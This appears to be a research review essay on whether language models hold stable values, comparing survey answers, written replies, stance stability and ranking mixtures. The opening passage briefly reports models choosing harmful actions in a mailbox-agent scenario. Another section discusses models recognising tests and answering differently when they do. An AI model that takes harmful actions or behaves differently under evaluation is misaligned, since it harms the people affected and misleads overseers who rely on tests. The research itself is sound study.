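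The rate of harm also fell when the model had to discover the conflict for itself by reading through a mailbox. Jaipersaud and Creager break that rate into two parts:

harmful actions per run = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

A rate of 4% could come from a model that always decides and chooses harm 4% of the time, or from one that decides in only 10% of runs and chooses harm in 40% of those. In the mailbox, the low rate came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, not from refusals. Like the neutral answers in the value rankings, these unfinished runs can make a model appear to have a preference it never expressed. A more capable agent with the same preferences could be much more harmful because it would finish more of its runs.

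## What disagreement says about a model's values

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether euthanasia should be legal, with "yes" and "no" as the options, and it picks "yes" 80 times. The same model then writes 100 short opinions, and a judge model labels 50 of them as supporting legal euthanasia and 50 as opposing it. There are at least four possible explanations for these invented results:

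- The model supports legal euthanasia about 80% of the time in both formats, but the judge model mislabels many of the paragraphs.
- The model recognises the multiple-choice question as a test and gives the answer that its training favoured, which it gives less often in ordinary writing.
- The model has no settled stance, so details such as the order of the options decide its answers.
- The model has several sets of priorities, such as one that puts personal choice first and one that puts protecting life first, and the format affects which one it follows.

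An extra experiment for each explanation would help to separate them.

| Explanation | Extra experiment | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Misread answers | People relabel the 100 paragraphs | About 80 support legal euthanasia, up from 50 |
| Recognised test | The researcher hides the same choice in a realistic request for advice | "Yes" falls from 80 to about 50 |
| No settled stance | The researcher lists "no" before "yes" | "Yes" falls from 80 to about 20 |
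| Several sets of priorities | The model answers 20 other questions that set personal choice against protecting life, each in a new conversation | Personal choice wins about 80% of the time in choices and 50% in paragraphs |

The experiments work best in combination. For example, a model that recognises tests could also produce the last pattern, but its choices would change once the researcher disguised the questions. More than one explanation can be partly right. Researchers have run experiments that bear on all four explanations, though rarely on the same models.

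### Misread answers

Fixed-choice questions provide the clearest evidence that researchers can misread a model. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues gave six models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten orders. They compared the option with the most likely first token to the option the model then chose in its written answer. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

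Refusals caused many of these mismatches, but the prompt also affected them. When it included a sample question with "C" as the answer, the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first letter was "C" about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread much more evenly.

For five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the order of the options changed. Some of this consistency may be misleading, because a model that refuses a question in every order looks perfectly consistent, and the smallest Llama 2 model refused about half the time. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues found that written answers were no more consistent than first-token answers for Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

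*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" made first-token readings more accurate on questions with correct answers. On a question about euthanasia, the same phrase would make it harder for the model to decline to answer.

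Answers remain somewhat unstable even with better methods of reading them. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to models from five families. They read each answer in three ways, using the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole option, and ten written replies. All three readings changed considerably with the style of the prompt and the order or labels of the options, although larger models were steadier. For some models, more than half of the answers could change depending on whether the researchers used the probability of "A" or of "A" with a space before it, which is a different token.

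If models had steady values that poor readings missed, a good reading should predict what a model favours in practice. Shen and colleagues had models rate actions, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home, and compared the ratings with the models' survey answers. Most correlations were only 0.1 to 0.3, whichever reading they used. Somewhat weak correlations are understandable, since a model can value family highly and still think a care home is sensible. Misreading also explains little of the disagreement in WorldPOLL, where a hand check found only 3 wrong labels among 90 outputs.

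### Answers to a recognised test

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the replies the models would likely give users. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model completed a long and a short questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, and a long and a short one on five personality traits, including agreeableness.

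For the replies, the researchers used 104 real requests for help or advice, with five possible replies to each. In earlier research, 681 people had completed the short questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if people's scores on that value had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their ratings of the reply. The model's score for a value was then

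score = average over requests of [average of log P(reply | request)],

where the inner average covers the replies that express the value, and P is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply.

Long replies get lower scores under this formula. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a reply of 50 tokens scores about −35 and one of 100 tokens about −69. A value could rank low just because the replies that express it are long. The researchers repeated the analysis with scores per token, and the gap between questionnaires and replies remained.

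This table shows how well the rankings of values and traits agreed, averaged over the eight models. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings.

| Rankings compared | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and likely replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and likely replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

In all eight models, power ranked higher in the likely replies than on the long questionnaire. This fits the idea that models give socially desirable answers to questionnaires, since wanting power sounds bad. But hedonism ranked lower in the replies in all eight, which is harder to explain that way.

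The researchers then tested whether models could recognise what an item measures. They showed seven of the models each item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the two matched. The average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. An item about having "a forgiving nature" obviously measures agreeableness, but it is not obvious what a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend measures.

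A model can recognise what an item measures without adjusting its answer. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote all 84 items in the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking after everyone else has finished. The trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in the models' answers before the rewriting and 24% afterwards. For values, the share fell less, from 53% to 43%, and the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

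This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models look more consistent, at least on personality. But a rewritten item may be a worse measure of the trait. For example, people may keep talking because they are nervous rather than because they have the trait. If people's answers to the rewritten items also became less consistent, that would explain part of the fall in the models' consistency.

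Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect of obvious wording. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the share of variation that values explained from 42% to 61% with the original items, but left it at 45% with the rewritten ones.

When the researchers told models to answer as a member of a group, such as young or right-wing people, the questionnaire answers usually shifted towards that group's real survey answers, but the likely replies showed no such pattern. The male and female roles even seem to have moved the replies in the same direction. The shift for the female role resembled how real women differ from the average (0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1), while the shift for the male role was roughly the reverse of how real men differ from it (−0.59).

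But the replies are a weak measure of values even for people. The value expressed in a reply explained about 4% of the variation in the models' scores, no better than chance, and only about 8% of the variation in people's average ratings. Comparing 53% on a questionnaire with 4% in replies therefore makes the models look more inconsistent than they are.

Models' political lean can persist in ordinary conversation, which suggests that it isn't only a reaction to tests. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave American survey questions to 41 models, and all of them leaned Democratic. They also gave five models the opening questions from 883 real political conversations with ChatGPT, and three judge models labelled the replies. Between 64% and 80% of each model's replies were neutral, but the rest were more often liberal than conservative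 for every model. The judges agreed only modestly (kappa 0.38). The survey questions offered only two sides, so the neutral replies in conversation don't show that the models had recognised the survey as a test.

### No settled stance

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for saying that a model has a political worldview. The model must take the same stance however the researcher words the question, and its stances on related policies must be consistent with one another. If it meets only the first condition, they say it has a political bias.

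One study tested six models on 239 policy statements from online voting guides in seven European countries. It collected 30 answers to each prompt and checked that these clearly favoured one side. It also used paraphrases, negations and opposites of each statement, and swapped the answer options.

With paraphrases, the largest model, Llama 2 70B, was about as consistent (kappa 0.89) as six students who answered a sample of the statements (0.90). It was less consistent than the students with negation. Adding "not" to a statement should reverse a consistent respondent's answer, so kappa should be strongly negative. It was −0.69 for the students and −0.36 for Llama 2 70B. Some of the model's failures may come from misreading the negated statement rather than from lacking a stance.

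On the statements that passed every test, the larger models tended to support both the welfare state and law and order, and had no clear stance on migration. Ceron and colleagues therefore conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview. Their standard for consistency is demanding, because someone can sensibly want both generous welfare and strict policing. Most people would also fail it, since research cited by Aldahoul and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views.

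A model's average can also look moderate when its views are mixed. In the survey by Aldahoul and colleagues, Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. To measure such mixtures, the researchers scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of the scores. The variance averaged 0.60 for the models, about the same as for strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter's 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means about 82% of the answers were on one side.

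The models' votes split more evenly on Supreme Court cases than on bills in Congress. On the court cases, the median variance was 0.99, which corresponds to siding with one party's justices about 55% of the time and with the other's 45%. On the bills, the reported variance was 0.66, which corresponds to about 79% and 21%, though the researchers describe this as an even split too. The near-even split on court cases may be weak evidence of the models' values, because it is often unclear from a short description of a case which side is liberal.

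#### Stances under pressure

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, tested whether arguments change a model's stance. They gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, first alone, then with a supporting argument and with a counter-argument. A classifier labelled each free-text reply as agreement or disagreement, and a stance counted as stable if the arguments did not change it. About half of the 228 combinations of model and statement were unstable.

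To find out whether unstable stances reflect uncertainty, the researchers had ten of the models respond to each statement 20 times and grouped the responses by meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely the responses spread across these groups. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unstable stance has higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that entropy separates unstable stances from stable ones perfectly.

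The AUROC averaged 0.65 across the ten models, which means that, given one stable and one unstable stance, entropy picked out the unstable one about two times in three. The models ranged from 0.54 to 0.78, and the paper's introduction gives only the highest figure, from Llama 2 70B. Each model's AUROC is also imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements.

Unstable stances were easier to change by training. Fine-tuning models on right-wing answers turned about 58% of their unstable left-wing stances into stable right-wing ones, but a much smaller share of their stable left-wing stances. The stability labels are therefore useful to anyone who wants to change a model's politics. They are weaker evidence that a model had no stance to begin with, because people with real opinions also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

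#### Different answers to identical prompts

A model's answers can change even when the prompt stays the same. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji that went with a tweet, five times per tweet, with sampling randomness set low. The answers varied for more than half of the tweets, while answers to mathematics problems were stable. Predicting an emoji isn't a normative question, so this result only hints at how models behave when several answers seem reasonable.

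The result also suggests more inconsistency than there is. A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row for only 44% of tweets (0.85⁵), so the other 56% would show at least one change. Moral choices can vary in a similar way without any obvious cause. Reblitz-Richardson's test model acted against its own judgment in a tenth of scenarios without pressure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do have values. They gave survey questions to 106 models and found that each model's answers varied around a fairly stable centre. In the invented euthanasia example, such a model would have a stable 80% chance of saying "yes", even though its next answer would be uncertain.

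### Several sets of priorities

Contradictory choices can come from rankings that are each perfectly coherent. Suppose a model must decide whom to save, and each time it picks one of these rankings at random:

- child, doctor, athlete
- doctor, athlete, child
- athlete, child, doctor

The model will save the child over the doctor two times out of three, the doctor over the athlete two times out of three, and the athlete over the child two times out of three. A single ranking with independent random errors can't produce this pattern. Under such a ranking, a model that usually saved the child over the doctor and the doctor over the athlete would save the child over the athlete at least as often.

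Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such patterns in seven open models. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the American city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, the contradictions were too large for any single ranking with random errors to explain. They remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

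The researchers then fitted a mixture of rankings, in which the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, αₖ is the share of choices under that ranking that amount to a coin toss, and θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ranking. As before, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

The next table shows the effective number of rankings. This number is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight, and it grows as the weight spreads across more rankings. Asterisks mark fits that the researchers flagged as unreliable.

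| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The mixture of rankings generally predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But the method allowed at most five rankings, and in tests on simulated data it became less accurate when there really were five, so the figures near 5 are the least trustworthy.

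Explaining some models' moral choices takes several rankings, but Gemma 4 31B had only one. It protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals.

The factual tasks give a reason not to treat every ranking as a set of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet OLMo 3 seemed to use almost five. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual results to confusion and the moral ones to plural values, but the same statistical pattern appears in both. They acknowledge having no independent check on what the rankings represent.

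All the comparisons were forced choices, so they can't show whether a model follows a different ranking when it writes. Researchers could test this by having the same models write about the same dilemmas and checking whether the texts match one of the rankings found in the models' choices.

#### Answers that go together

If a model adopts one set of priorities for a whole conversation, its answers within that conversation should be consistent with each other. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested this on four small models with 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He treated each conversation as one respondent and calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions. For instance, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home.

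When Mistral explained its reasoning and its answers included some randomness, its average answers were very close to those of Americans. The mean squared difference was 0.022, within the range of differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). But its answers correlated with one another very differently than Americans' answers did. On a measure of that difference, Mistral was 1.62 from Americans, while the two most different countries were 0.95 apart.

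Mistral's answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were. This could mean that it adopted one set of priorities per conversation. However, it answered all the questions in a single conversation, so it may just have kept its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. This is why each question in the invented example needs a new conversation.

The match with American averages was also sensitive to how tokens were chosen. When Mistral always produced its most likely token, its difference from those averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188, which is more than the difference between the United States and Iran.

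### Whether a value has to be consistent

Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in its judgments across many contexts. By that definition, a model that takes opposite sides when it writes and when it classifies has no value on that issue, even if it does so reliably.

Another view is that values are dispositions, and dispositions can depend on circumstances. A glass is still fragile if it survives a fall in thick packaging. People can be blunt with friends and tactful with strangers, and we don't usually conclude that they place no value on honesty. Aldahoul and colleagues similarly write that a model has no single underlying ideology, only "a family of conditional response distributions" that depend on its role and instructions. They therefore describe their results as the positions a model expresses as a voter, a legislator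 or a judge.

This view still needs some limits, or any pattern of answers would count as a value. One reasonable limit is that the circumstances must provide a reason to answer differently, as a friend's request for frank advice does and the order of two options does not. The change from choosing to writing falls in between. A paragraph has room for conditions and exceptions, so a model could pick "yes" on legalizing euthanasia and then write mostly about safeguards against abuse, but the extra room gives it no reason to oppose legalization outright.

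The base version of Mistral Nemo, which Aldahoul and colleagues tested, is an extreme case. It supported every policy when "support" was the first option and opposed every policy when "oppose" was. Its answers were perfectly predictable, but they revealed only a tendency to pick the first option.
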